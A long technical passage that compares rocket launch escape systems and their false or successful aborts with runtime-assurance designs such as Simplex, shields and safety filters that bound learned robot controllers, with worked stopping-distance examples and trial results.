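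MS-10 failed inside that former gap. Engineers had noticed that the escape system did not cover this part of the flight, and they had added and tested equipment for it decades before anybody needed it. The tower's good test record alone would have given them no reason to examine the seconds after it separated.

Zak describes a six-second pause in the trigger after the boosters separate, which gives the core time to steady itself so that an ordinary jolt does not cause an abort. The published times do not quite fit this, because a six-second pause starting at 117.80 seconds would have ended at 123.80, more than two seconds after the reported abort. The pause may have started earlier, or one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, the designers accepted a delay at a dangerous moment to avoid false aborts, much as Apollo's designers switched off the automatic triggers before a planned engine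 shutdown.

### New Shepard and triggers that measure effects

The third escape had no crew. On September 12, 2022, Blue Origin's New Shepard, a reusable rocket built for short flights to the edge of space, was carrying research equipment over West Texas when its engine nozzle failed 1 minute and 4 seconds into the flight, as Berger reported in *Blue Origin provides a detailed analysis of its launch failure* (2023).

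Blue Origin traced the failure to metal fatigue. Changes to the engine's cooling had made the nozzle run hotter than engineers expected, and when part of it broke, the thrust no longer pointed straight, which triggered the escape system. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2023), which oversaw the investigation, adds that onboard systems detected the fault, started the abort and shut down the engine. The capsule landed undamaged. Neither organization gives the time between the nozzle's failure and the firing of the escape motor.

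Blue Origin's engineers had not predicted the hot nozzle, and the Soyuz designers had no instrument to detect a bent rod. Both escape systems worked because their triggers measured whether the rocket was pushing or pointing the wrong way, an effect that many faults share. Such a trigger can catch failures that nobody listed in advance, as long as the effect appears early enough to leave time for an escape.

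The 1983 fire did not meet that condition. A burning rocket stands upright and still until its structure gives way, so a tilt sensor would have reacted only when the rocket was already falling. Catching the fire earlier required a way to detect flames or heat, and in practice Shumilin did this by watching through his periscope.

### Firings that nobody wanted

NASA's one-person Mercury capsules had an escape tower before Apollo did. The tower's motor produced 52,000 pounds of thrust for about 0.78 seconds, according to Baber, Carter and English in *Flight Test of a Little Joe Boosted Full-Scale Spacecraft Model*. Starting in 1959, NASA tested the tower at Wallops Island, Virginia, on a small solid-fuel booster called Little Joe, the predecessor of Apollo's Little Joe II.

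In the first attempt with a live escape system, Little Joe 1 on August 21, 1959, the escape motor fired about half an hour before the scheduled launch and carried the capsule off while the booster stayed on its stand. Nobody was hurt. CosmoQuest's *This Week in Rocket History Little Joe 2* (2021) attributes the early firing to poor wiring in the escape system and says the accident proved the system worked. The motor did work, but the layer as a whole failed because the main parachute did not open and the capsule was lost.

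NASA repeated the test on November 4, and this time the motor was late. A pressure sensor was supposed to start the escape when the pressure of the oncoming air, called dynamic pressure, was highest. According to WordDisk's *Little Joe 1A*, the signal came but the motor took several seconds to build up thrust, so the capsule left after dynamic pressure had fallen below the intended value. The test only missed a data point, but in an emergency the delay could have meant a missed abort, since a crew may have only a few seconds of warning. A month later, a flight described by Baber and colleagues tested an escape in thin air at very high speed. It succeeded, and the rhesus monkey on board came back unharmed.

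Little Joe 5, launched on November 8, 1960, carried a production capsule and was meant to test an escape at the highest dynamic pressure. About 16 seconds after liftoff, the escape motor and the small motor for discarding the tower both fired too early. The capsule stayed clamped to the booster, and the two flew on together until they hit the Atlantic. Investigators suspected that air loads had bent the structure near the clamp and moved switches meant to detect separation. A repeat flight in March 1961, Little Joe 5A, also had an early firing.

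#### A flight of four inches

Two weeks after Little Joe 5, on November 21, 1960, NASA tried to launch an uncrewed Mercury capsule on a Redstone, the larger rocket that would later carry its first astronaut. The flight was meant to last 15.8 minutes and reach 209 kilometers, according to Drew Ex Machina's *The Infamous Launch Abort of NASA's Mercury-Redstone 1* (2020). NASA's *The Four-Inch Flight* reports that the rocket rose four or five inches at most, its engine stopped, and it settled back on its fins. The escape tower shot up 4,000 feet without the capsule and landed about 400 yards away. Three seconds after the tower left, the capsule's parachutes began to pop out of its top.

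Two plugs at the base of the rocket had come out in the wrong order. For a few hundredths of a second the rocket had no electrical connection to the ground, and a stray current passed through a relay that shut down the engine. The capsule's circuits treated the shutdown as the normal end of powered flight, when the tower is no longer needed, so they discarded it. They then released the parachutes because the capsule was at low altitude, where a returning capsule would need them.

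The circuits were following the sequence for a successful launch, so this was not strictly an abort. It may have been more dangerous than a false abort. An astronaut would have been left on top of a fully fueled rocket with no escape motor, and the wind could have caught the parachute hanging outside and pulled the rocket over.

#### The Soyuz accident of December 1966

The deadliest false firing followed a launch that automatic equipment had correctly stopped. On December 14, 1966, as an uncrewed Soyuz ignited its engines at Baikonur, a diagnostic system found a problem in one of the side boosters and shut the engines down. The launch team switched off the rocket's flight controls, and workers went out to the pad to make the vehicle safe.

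The gyroscopes inside the rocket were still spinning, and could coast for as long as 40 minutes after losing power, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *From bad to worse*. A free gyroscope keeps pointing in the same direction relative to the stars, while a rocket on the pad turns with the Earth, so the angle between them slowly grew even though the rocket stayed on the pad. About 27 minutes after the failed launch, the angle passed the abort limit and the sensors sent the escape signal. The escape system still had power because its designers wanted it to protect a crew on the pad as well as in flight.

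The size of the angle fits this explanation, since the Earth turns about 15 degrees an hour, or 6.8 degrees in 27 minutes. One early theory about the accident held that a service arm had tilted the rocket past the escape system's seven-degree limit.

The motor lifted the capsule away, and the capsule landed safely by parachute. But the charges that separated it from the rocket had cut pipes full of flammable coolant and set it alight. Pumps kept feeding the fire until it reached the propellant tanks, and after about two minutes the rocket began to explode. An officer suffocated while sheltering beneath the pad, and two conscripts who went to check the underground passages were overcome by oxygen vapor and died the next day.

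A live test of the escape system three days earlier had started the same kind of coolant fire. It did not spread, because the test vehicle's propellant tanks were empty and its coolant pumps were off, and this made the danger look smaller than it was. With a launch coming up, the engineers did not analyze the fire further, partly because they thought the escape motor was very unlikely to fire on the pad.

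#### Why voting would not have prevented these firings

Two-out-of-three voting protects against one sensor giving a wrong reading while the other two are right. The Soyuz gyroscopes correctly measured an angle that had nothing to do with the rocket going off course, and three of them would have drifted together. The Redstone's engine really had shut down. On Little Joe 5, if investigators were right about the bent structure, several switches mounted in the same place could have moved at once.

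Each circuit applied a reasonable rule at the wrong stage of the operation. An *interlock* can prevent this kind of mistake by requiring a condition to hold before a signal can have any effect. After the 1966 accident, Soviet engineers planned to block all in-flight abort commands until liftoff and to add a way to disarm the escape system remotely before workers approached. Apollo's automatic system also normally needed a liftoff signal.

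An interlock can also endanger a crew by making the escape system harder to fire when it is needed. The 1966 accident gave engineers good reason to make firing on the pad harder, but in the 1983 fire, difficulty firing the system nearly killed Titov and Strekalov. If the Soviet block was still in use then, the automatic in-flight triggers could not have saved them, because their rocket had not left the ground. *Russia's history of aborted manned space launches* (2018) says that the automatic abort sequence failed that night but does not explain how.

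False aborts can also happen in flight. In April 1968 a short circuit in an uncrewed Soviet lunar spacecraft triggered an abort during the climb and ended the flight of a working Proton rocket. The capsule came down intact.

The false-abort term in the risk formula, *S* × *D*, used an invented value for *D*, a 5 percent chance that a false abort kills the crew. That value assumed that the escape goes normally once it has started. On Little Joe 5, however, the premature signal fired the motor while the capsule was still clamped down, and a crew would have died. If every false abort were fatal, the total risk in the earlier example would rise from 0.0040 to 0.0050 per launch. The formula also counts only crew deaths, so the Soyuz accident would have added nothing to its total, since the capsule was empty and the dead were all on the ground.

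### When the escape hardware explodes

Engineers have since built escape systems without towers. SpaceX's Crew Dragon has eight liquid-fuel engines in the walls of the capsule, which push it off the rocket instead of pulling it. The engines stay attached, so the crew have a means of escape all the way to orbit. Keeping the engines attached also means carrying high-pressure tanks of toxic propellants, which ignite on contact with each other, throughout the mission.

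On April 20, 2019, a Crew Dragon exploded on a test stand at Cape Canaveral while engineers were preparing to fire its escape engines. The capsule was empty, and nobody was hurt. It had flown to the space station and back without a crew the month before.

SpaceX's investigation found that liquid oxidizer had leaked past a valve into the high-pressure helium tubes. When the escape system pressurized, about a tenth of a second before the engines were due to light, the helium drove a slug of this liquid into a titanium valve hard enough to break and ignite it. SpaceX replaced the valves with *burst disks*, thin seals that stay completely closed until high pressure breaks them.

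Unlike an ordinary leak, this one was harmless until the escape system pressurized for use, so a normal flight could end safely without revealing it. A crew might have learned of it only when they tried to escape. In the risk formula, the fault would have lowered *R*, the chance that the escape works, and added a new way for a false abort to kill.

Apollo's solid motors had no valves or tanks that could leak, and the crew discarded them a few minutes after launch. But a solid-fuel escape system can still be dangerous. The Soyuz tower of 1966 used solid fuel, and the charges and coolant pipes around it were enough to start the fire.

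### What later tests added

NASA, private companies, China and India have tested newer escape systems. The table lists the main tests and what each added to Apollo's six.

| Test | Date | How the abort began | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion pad abort | May 6, 2010 | Planned command | A motor that steers the capsule during the escape |
| Crew Dragon pad abort | May 6, 2015 | Planned command | Liquid engines built into the capsule |
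| Orion ascent abort | July 2, 2019 | Planned point in flight | Active steering at high speed |
| Starliner pad abort | November 4, 2019 | Planned command | Liquid engines below the capsule and a landing on airbags |
| Crew Dragon in-flight abort | January 19, 2020 | Planned loss of thrust | Escape from the type of rocket that carries crews |
| Gaganyaan in-flight abort (India) | October 21, 2023 | Planned point in flight | First in-flight test of India's system |
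| Mengzhou pad abort (China) | June 17, 2025 | Planned command | A new capsule for lunar missions |
| Mengzhou in-flight abort (China) | February 11, 2026 | Planned point in flight | Escape from the first stage of China's new crew rocket |

Orion, the capsule NASA built for its return to the Moon, has a steering motor that can correct its path from the start of an abort. Apollo's canards could only swing the capsule around once, after the main motor had burned out. In the 2010 test, Orion rose about 6,000 feet and landed 6,900 feet away. For the 2019 test, NASA launched an Orion on a motor from a retired missile and started the abort at about 31,000 feet. The test capsule had no parachutes, so the flight tested the escape but not the safe state that should follow it.

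Several of the tests revealed faults in parts that people might have trusted after an earlier success. On the first Crew Dragon test, one of the eight engines burned its propellants in the wrong proportions, which made no practical difference. On Boeing's Starliner test, one of the three main parachutes did not open properly, and the capsule landed on the other two, as an Apollo capsule had done in 1964. India also tested landing separately in August 2025, when a helicopter dropped a dummy Gaganyaan capsule to check its parachutes.

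Pad tests provide almost no evidence about failure detection, because engineers send the abort command themselves. In the in-flight tests of Orion, Gaganyaan and Mengzhou, the abort began when the vehicle reached a chosen altitude, speed or dynamic pressure. This required accurate sensors, but the system did not have to recognize a failure. In China's Mengzhou test of February 2026, the rocket was sound enough to keep flying after the capsule separated and then make a controlled descent into the sea.

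Crew Dragon's 2020 test came closest to covering the whole chain. The Falcon 9 rocket's engines were to shut down about a minute and a half into the flight, and the capsule was to detect the loss of thrust by itself and start the escape. The test used the same kinds of sensors, decision logic, engines, parachutes and rocket as crewed flights, a combination no Apollo test had.

Even so, the engineers chose a failure they knew the system was designed to detect, and a complete loss of thrust is among the easiest failures to sense. The test showed that the parts were properly connected, but not how many kinds of failure the sensors would miss. MS-10 and New Shepard provide better evidence on that, because their escape systems had to detect failures nobody had staged.

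### Why the record gives no success rate

This table groups the cases by what the escape system did. It leaves out planned tests that went well and Apollo's A-003 test, in which the booster broke up unexpectedly and the escape system worked.

| Case | Type | Crew on board | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz pad fire, 1983 | Successful escape | Two | Bruised; main command path had failed |
| Soyuz MS-10, 2018 | Successful escape | Two | Unhurt |
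| New Shepard, 2022 | Successful escape | None | Capsule undamaged |
| Little Joe 1A, 1959 | Late firing in a test | None | Intended pressure missed |
| Little Joe 1, 1959 | False firing on the ground | None | Capsule lost |
| Little Joe 5, 1960 | False firing in flight | None | Capsule and booster destroyed |
| Mercury-Redstone 1, 1960 | Tower discarded by mistake | None | Capsule left on a fueled rocket |
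| Soyuz, December 1966 | False firing on the ground | None | Three deaths |
| Soviet lunar spacecraft, 1968 | False abort in flight | None | Capsule intact; mission lost |

All three real emergencies in the table ended in successful escapes. Under the method used for the Apollo tests, three successes in a row support a reliability of only at least 0.05^(1/3), or about 37 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Counting only the two escapes with crews on board lowers that bound to about 22 percent.

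Even these low figures depend on an assumption the record doesn't support, that three different systems can be counted as repeated trials of one machine: a tower that two operators fired by radio, a set of fairing motors controlled by a computer, and a motor built into a suborbital capsule. The Soyuz escape system alone has had several designs. RussianSpaceWeb describes major changes for Soyuz T and again for its successor, and the first version did not have the motors that saved the MS-10 crew.

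A table of how often escape systems work when called on also leaves out emergencies in which there was none to use, so it is a poor measure of coverage. Drew Ex Machina points out that the Space Shuttle had no survivable way to abort during its first two minutes of flight. The shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in 1986, and the accident doesn't count as an escape system failure because the crew had no escape system to use.

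Reports of the successes are uneven too. Soviet authorities gave no details of the 1983 fire for about a month, according to Drew Ex Machina. The Space Review's *Things that go boom in the night* describes how American reconnaissance satellites photographed the blackened pad and US officials then told the press. The full story came out only years later, and accounts still disagree. Evans writes that the rocket exploded six seconds after the escape, and Spacefacts' *Launch failures* gives a delay of 20 seconds before the radio command worked, twice the usual figure. The final report on New Shepard is closed to the public because it contains proprietary and export-controlled information. A false firing on a secret program, or one that damaged nothing, could easily be missing from the list.

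An escape system can miss an abort only in an emergency, but it can fire falsely whenever it has power, including during tests, countdowns and the hours after a canceled launch. A false-firing rate should therefore be based on the total time these systems have had power, which nobody seems to have added up. Dividing the false firings in the table by the number of launches would mean little, especially since most of them happened during the first ten years of escape-system development.

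Crewed Soyuz launches give a rough upper limit on the chance of a false abort. Of the 147 that Ryan counted, three ended in aborts, in 1975, 1983 and 2018, and all three followed real failures. The other 144 had no false abort. If the chance of one were higher than about 2 percent per launch, 144 launches without one would be less likely than one in twenty. The risk formula used an illustrative value of 0.001, about twenty times lower. The Soyuz record is consistent with that value, but confirming it would take about 3,000 sound launches without a false abort.

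## How a non-learned layer can bound a learned controller

Apollo's abort limits depended on which malfunctions engineers had simulated. Runtime assurance instead triggers at the edge of the recoverable set, the set of states from which a trusted backup can still keep the machine safe, so it does not need a list of malfunctions. If certain premises hold, engineers can prove that the machine stays safe whatever the main controller does, even if that controller is a neural network that nobody can explain.

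### The Simplex architecture

The method began as a way to upgrade software safely. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never adopted a better production process, partly because the last change to its control software had stopped the plant.

The usual safeguard was to run copies of one program on several computers and use the majority's output. But the copies share the program's design errors, so they fail together. Voting also makes upgrades difficult, because a new version has no effect until it runs on a majority of the computers, and then a bug in it can bring down the whole system.

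The *Simplex architecture*, developed by Sha and colleagues, pairs a controller that does the job well but is too complicated to verify with a verifiable, simpler one that only has to keep the machine safe. A monitor, or "decision module", chooses between them. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the same kind of switching. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) explains that the combined system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complicated one. Engineers now often use a neural network as the complicated controller.

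In a version given by Hobbs and colleagues, the monitor applies this rule at every check:

*u* = *a* if *f*(*x*, *a*) is in ℛ; otherwise *u* = *b*.

Here *x* is the current state, such as the machine's position and speed. The learned controller proposes the command *a*, the backup proposes *b*, and *u* is the command that reaches the motors. The function *f*(*x*, *a*) predicts the state at the next check if the machine carries out *a*, and ℛ is the recoverable set.

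The guarantee follows from this rule. Suppose the machine starts in ℛ. The monitor accepts the learned controller's command only if the next state is also in ℛ. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup acts and keeps the machine in ℛ. Either way the next state is recoverable, and the same argument applies at every later check.

This argument doesn't depend on how good the learned controller is. A badly trained network would make the backup act more often, but it could not make the machine unsafe. The guarantee doesn't cover usefulness, however, so a robot that its backup keeps stationary would still satisfy it.

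Finding ℛ is the hard part. For a machine whose motion is roughly linear, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes how to calculate an ellipsoid of recoverable states, where *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1. The matrix *P* sets the ellipsoid's shape and size, and *x*ᵀ*Px* combines all the measurements in *x* into one number. For more complicated machines, the monitor can instead simulate the backup at every check and confirm that it would bring the machine to a safe place. Longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and to errors in the model.

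Simulation allows the backup to be unverified, because the monitor checks each escape plan before relying on it. If the backup later fails to produce a new safe plan, the machine follows the last plan that passed.

### How far ahead a robot must brake

A robot moving toward a wall shows what the recoverable set means in practice. It moves at a constant 10 meters per second, and its brakes slow it by 5 meters per second every second. It takes 0.2 seconds to respond to a stop command, and the monitor checks its distance from the wall every 0.1 seconds. The distance at which the monitor must order a stop is

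*d* = *v*²/(2*r*) + *v*(*t* + *p*) + *e*,

where *v* is the speed, *r* the braking rate, *t* the reaction time, *p* the time between checks and *e* the largest error in the measured distance. With perfect sensing, this gives 10 meters for braking, 2 for the reaction and 1 for the gap between checks, or 13 meters in total. If the sensor can be wrong by a meter, the distance rises to 14.

The gap between checks matters because the robot might pass one check at just over 13 meters away and be just over 12 meters away at the next. It then travels another 2 meters before its brakes respond, and braking takes the remaining 10.

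The time between that last possible stop order and the collision it prevents corresponds to an escape system's warning time. At 10 meters per second, the robot would cover the 12 meters in 1.2 seconds without braking. The Saturn V's first stage required up to 3.30 seconds of warning. But the robot's monitor can measure the distance to the wall and so detect when time is running out, whereas nobody could measure how long a failing booster had left before it exploded.

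The figure of 13 meters also depends on the robot's speed staying constant until the brakes take hold. If the learned controller could accelerate the robot at 5 meters per second squared until then, the robot would reach 11.5 meters per second and need about 16.5 meters to stop. A monitor meant to work whatever the controller does has to allow for this acceleration. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), engineers commonly do so by shrinking the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long each time step lasts.

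### Shields and safety filters

A *shield* blocks forbidden actions and leaves the learned controller free to choose among the rest. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, give a definition of permitted actions that fits this idea:

*P*(*x*) = {*a* : *φ*(*x*, *a*) is true}.

*P*(*x*) is the set of actions permitted in state *x*, and *φ* is the safety rule that determines whether action *a* is in that set. For a robot that can go forward, turn left, turn right or stop, the shield might remove "forward" near a wall and leave the other three actions available.

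The shield's guarantee depends on *φ*. If *φ* forbids only actions that would break a limit immediately, the robot may reach a state where every action leads to a crash, so *P*(*x*) is empty. If *φ* requires the next state to be recoverable, a permitted action always exists and the Simplex guarantee applies.

Shields are also useful during training. In reinforcement learning, engineers can discourage dangerous actions by subtracting from the reward, but Hobbs and colleagues note that such penalties are hard to weight properly and do not guarantee safety in operation. A shield lets the network learn by trial and error while blocking the most dangerous actions before they reach the machine.

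A *safety filter* changes the proposed command as little as possible instead of replacing it. It chooses the command *u* that

minimizes ‖*u* − *a*‖², subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

The first part measures how far *u* is from the learned controller's command *a*. The *barrier function* *h* measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and *ḣ* is its rate of change under the command *u*. *α* is zero when the margin is zero and increases as the margin does. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero.

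For the robot, *h* can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, or *d* − *v*²/10. The simplest choice for *α* is the margin itself, so *α*(*h*) = *h*. If the delays are ignored, the filter then allows the following at 10 meters per second.

| Distance to the wall | Safety margin *h* | Limit on the learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| 25 meters | 15 meters | May accelerate by up to 2.5 meters per second squared |
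| 20 meters | 10 meters | May hold its speed but not accelerate |
| 15 meters | 5 meters | Must brake at half strength or more |
| 10 meters | 0 | Must brake at full strength |

A Simplex monitor that ignored the same delays would do nothing until 10 meters from the wall and then brake fully. The filter brakes more gently but starts much earlier. Setting *α*(*h*) to 2*h* would let the robot hold its speed until 15 meters, but it would then have to brake harder.

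Experts disagree about whether filters reduce "chatter", or rapid back-and-forth changes. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with the switching in Simplex and recommend filters as a remedy. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chatter among the weaknesses of filters, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off. It also notes that a filter has to solve an optimization problem in every control period. If the solver fails or finishes late, the guarantee may no longer hold. A Simplex monitor has less to calculate if engineers have worked out the recoverable set in advance.

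### How the premises can fail

All three designs rely on a correct model, an accurate measurement of the state, a working actuator and enough time. The table shows the worst case for the robot if its monitor uses the 13-meter rule and one of these conditions fails. The speed at impact is √(*v*² − 2*rs*), where *s* is the distance left when braking starts.

| Premise | Failure | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
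| Correct model | A wet floor halves the braking rate | 7.1 meters per second |
| Accurate state | The sensor reads one meter too far | 3.2 meters per second |
| Working actuator | The brakes do not respond | 10 meters per second |
| Enough time | The reaction takes 0.4 seconds instead of 0.2 | 4.5 meters per second |

The model includes everything the monitor assumes about the machine and its surroundings. Engineers can allow for errors in it by assuming a range of conditions and requiring the backup to work in all of them. If the robot's floor might be wet, for example, they can plan for half the braking rate and order the stop at 23 meters. This protects only against conditions within the range. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine moves, so that a backup designed for the undamaged machine no longer works.

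An inaccurate measurement can make the layer itself dangerous. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters saves an aircraft by rolling its wings level and pulling up. If the navigation equipment failed, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore barred it from starting a recovery when a supporting system has failed. This prevents a harmful intervention but leaves the pilot unprotected. Software proofs often exclude measurement errors. Abdi and colleagues, for instance, assume that faults do not alter sensor readings, an assumption that can matter greatly in a design with shared sensors, such as Apollo's gyroscopes.

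The actuator premise is harder to satisfy on a robot than on Apollo. The escape system had its own motors, but a robot's backup usually has to use the same brakes and wheels as the learned controller. A learned controller that braked constantly could overheat the brakes before the backup needed them. The proof would then fail, unless the state *x* included the condition of the brakes and the monitor acted while they still worked.

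Sensing, calculation and the backup's action must all finish before the machine leaves the recoverable set. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticize existing backup designs for ignoring real-time deadlines for correcting the machine's course. A version of Simplex with three computers has such a deadline. Sha and colleagues prove that the other two computers remove a faulty leader within twice the longest sampling period after its violation becomes detectable. If the longest period were 0.1 seconds, the robot could travel 2 meters in that time.

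The monitor and backup must also keep running to bound the learned controller. In the original single-computer design, an operating system crash could stop all three at once, which is a common-cause failure. Abdi and colleagues reduce this risk by running the programs in a set order. The backup first places its safe command in the actuator's queue. The learned controller then proposes a command, and the monitor replaces the safe command only if the proposal passes the check. If the software crashes in between, the safe command is already in place. Apollo's designers similarly wired the booster so that a broken connection led toward an abort.

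A separate hardware timer restarts the whole computer if a critical program does not finish on time. This works only if the computer can restart and have the backup running again before the machine needs its next safe command.

### Switching too early or too late

The monitor has only an estimate of the recoverable set. If the estimate is too large, the monitor may wait until the backup can no longer help. If it is too small, the monitor interrupts the learned controller when nothing is wrong. Engineers who want a proof have to err toward a small estimate, so their uncertainty reduces the machine's performance.

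The monitor limits how fast the robot can move. With a one-meter sensing error, the robot needs 5 meters of clear space at 5 meters per second, 14 meters at 10, and 47 meters at 20. In a warehouse where it can never see more than 5 meters ahead, the monitor would hold it to 5 meters per second, however skilled its learned controller was. Better brakes or a more accurate sensor would raise that limit.

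Jäger and colleagues try to reduce this drawback by giving the monitor several backups and a recoverable set that depends on current conditions. A state that one backup cannot recover from may be safe with another, so the learned controller can stay in control longer.

Early switching can also reduce safety if it annoys the people who use the machine. One pilot said in a study of Auto GCAS that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In 1995, researchers had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers did not count a recovery as a nuisance if it started no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. They ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

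The right balance depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the fighter with an elevator, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign that somebody is in the way, because people can usually take the stairs if the elevator is out of service.

If the monitor returned control as soon as the robot was barely safe, the learned controller might accelerate toward the wall again and trigger another stop. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes that the monitor wait until the backup has stabilized the robot. The wait can vary, as long as the average time between switches is long enough.

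### When the monitor also relies on learning

A monitor can use a learned component in its safety rule or in its measurement of the state. A learned safety rule is easier to deal with, because engineers can check it against a model of the machine.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) does this for barrier functions that are themselves neural networks. Checking such a function for every possible state quickly becomes impractical. If each measurement needs 100 test points, a machine with six measurements needs 100⁶, or a trillion. The paper's monitor instead checks only the states that the machine could reach soon. It has to look ahead by the time needed to stop plus two check intervals, which is 2.4 seconds for the robot, and finish each calculation within one interval. If the learned function fails the check, the monitor can start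 the backup before the machine reaches the states where the function is wrong.

This does not help if the measured state *x* is wrong, which can happen when a self-driving car's monitor relies on a neural network to detect other road users. If the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor's calculations may be correct but assume an empty road. Because the network supplies *x*, the guarantee then depends on a learned component.

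One response is to make the perception system report its own uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues propose that it give explicit error bounds and return "unknown" in conditions it can't handle. Crenshaw had earlier taken a similar approach with small test cars that sometimes collided. The modified vision system reported a confidence level for each car's position, and the cars stopped when that level was too low.

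An error bound can serve directly as *e* in the stopping-distance formula, but a statistical bound will sometimes be wrong. If it holds in 99.9 percent of checks and the monitor makes ten checks a second, the error exceeds the bound once every 100 seconds on average. Most of those errors would occur when no obstacle was near, but errors can also cluster in fog or glare, when the monitor needs an accurate measurement. A network can also assign high confidence to a wrong measurement.

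Another response is to keep learning out of the monitor's most important measurement. *Perception Simplex*, an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, uses a conventional program to find obstacles in laser measurements. Engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle whose height *y* satisfies

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *x* is now the distance to the obstacle, and *k* and *b* are constants that depend on the sensor and the program. Distant obstacles therefore have to be taller. With invented values of 0.02 for *k* and 0.1 meters for *b*, the program would be certain to detect a 30-centimeter box only within 10 meters. The robot, with its one-meter sensing error, could then guarantee to stop for the box only at speeds up to about 8 meters per second.

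The program detects obstacles without identifying them, and its only response is a full stop. The car can therefore stop unnecessarily even when its neural networks are working well. Synergistic Simplex is designed to avoid some of these stops. When the learned controller proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the constraints that the action violated and requests another proposal. The safety layer uses its own action only if the new proposal also fails.

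The safety layer can also use some neural network outputs, such as lane position, although safety standards normally forbid this. Bansal and colleagues prove that doing so preserves the guarantees of Perception Simplex under stated conditions. Their analysis treats lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's results. But both can use the same sensors, so a dirty lens or heavy rain could affect both. The proof covers faults that spread from one program to another, but engineers have to rule out shared causes separately.

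## What trials and service records of such layers show

The guarantees of runtime assurance hold only when their assumptions are true, and engineers can find out how often they are only by using real machines. Researchers have published a few trials, most of them small, in which a fixed layer guarded a neural network. The fullest service record comes from fighter aircraft, where the layer guards a human pilot.

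### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran a neural network and its safety layer on one chip but in separate virtual machines. The separation was meant to keep a crash or intrusion on the network's side from reaching the safety side, which controlled the motors.

Their first machine was a pendulum that a motorized arm has to balance upright. The network learned to do this in simulation. The monitor repeatedly calculated *x*ᵀ*Px*, which is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. If the value passed 1, a conventional backup took over until the value fell below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevented rapid switching. In the run the paper illustrates, the network began to lose control after a hard push, and the backup steadied the pendulum and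 handed control back.

This monitor checked only the current state, although the Simplex guarantee requires checking the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could in principle have put the pendulum beyond recovery. They accepted the risk because their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious and because this never happened in their experiments. The pendulum's safety was therefore tested but not proven. The timing was also tight, since the slowest exchange with the network took 3.976 milliseconds and the controller had to issue a command every 4 milliseconds.

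The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20-meter corridor with two turns. The monitor measured the distance to walls and obstacles with a laser sensor. As the rover got closer, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 meters per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person cleared it to continue.

The researchers drove the rover toward a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 meters per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also imitated a cyberattack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more and the monitor slowed it several times, but the rover reached the end without a safety stop.

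The corridor was only about two meters wide, so the researchers kept the zones at the rover's sides small to avoid many false stops. They argued that this was safe because the network could not command more than 1 meter per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The rover got through, though the protection at its sides depended partly on the speed limit of the network being monitored. The network and the monitor also used the same laser distances, so a faulty laser sensor could have given both false readings.

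Nesti and colleagues describe individual runs but do not count violations or needless stops, and they report no run with the layer switched off. Their trials show that the layer can work on real hardware, but not how often it does.

### A delivery robot with reversed steering

Jäger and colleagues ran many more trials on a robot meant to deliver parcels along sidewalks. The robot had to stay within one meter of its path. Its monitor could choose between two backups, a slower one that could recover from more states and a faster one that usually recovered sooner.

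In each of 4,000 simulated runs, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never went more than 0.982 meters off its path. However, the simulation used the same equations that were used to calculate the recoverable sets, so it could not reveal errors in those equations. In a more realistic simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise, the robot strayed by as much as 3.3 meters.

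The monitor had predicted only one control period ahead, or 0.05 seconds. On the real robot, the researchers tried longer predictions, with five to ten faults for each combination of backup and curve. The table adds up their results for three backups on three curves.

| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Interventions | Violations of the one-meter limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 meters |
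| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 meters |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 meters |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 meters |

With the prediction time that had produced no violations in 4,000 simulated runs, the real robot had 27 violations in 48 interventions. All three violations at 0.5 seconds happened when the monitor could use both backups, although having a second backup had looked like an improvement in simulation. Jäger and colleagues trace them to moments when the monitor switched directly to the faster backup.

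The results don't include a count of needless interventions. One is described, which lasted a single control period, when the navigation software replanned the path and its curvature suddenly jumped. There may have been others. On the gentlest curve, the 0.5-second monitor intervened 25 to 28 times with each backup, after at most ten faults. Some of these interventions could have been repeated responses to one lasting fault, so the difference between interventions and faults is not the number of false alarms.

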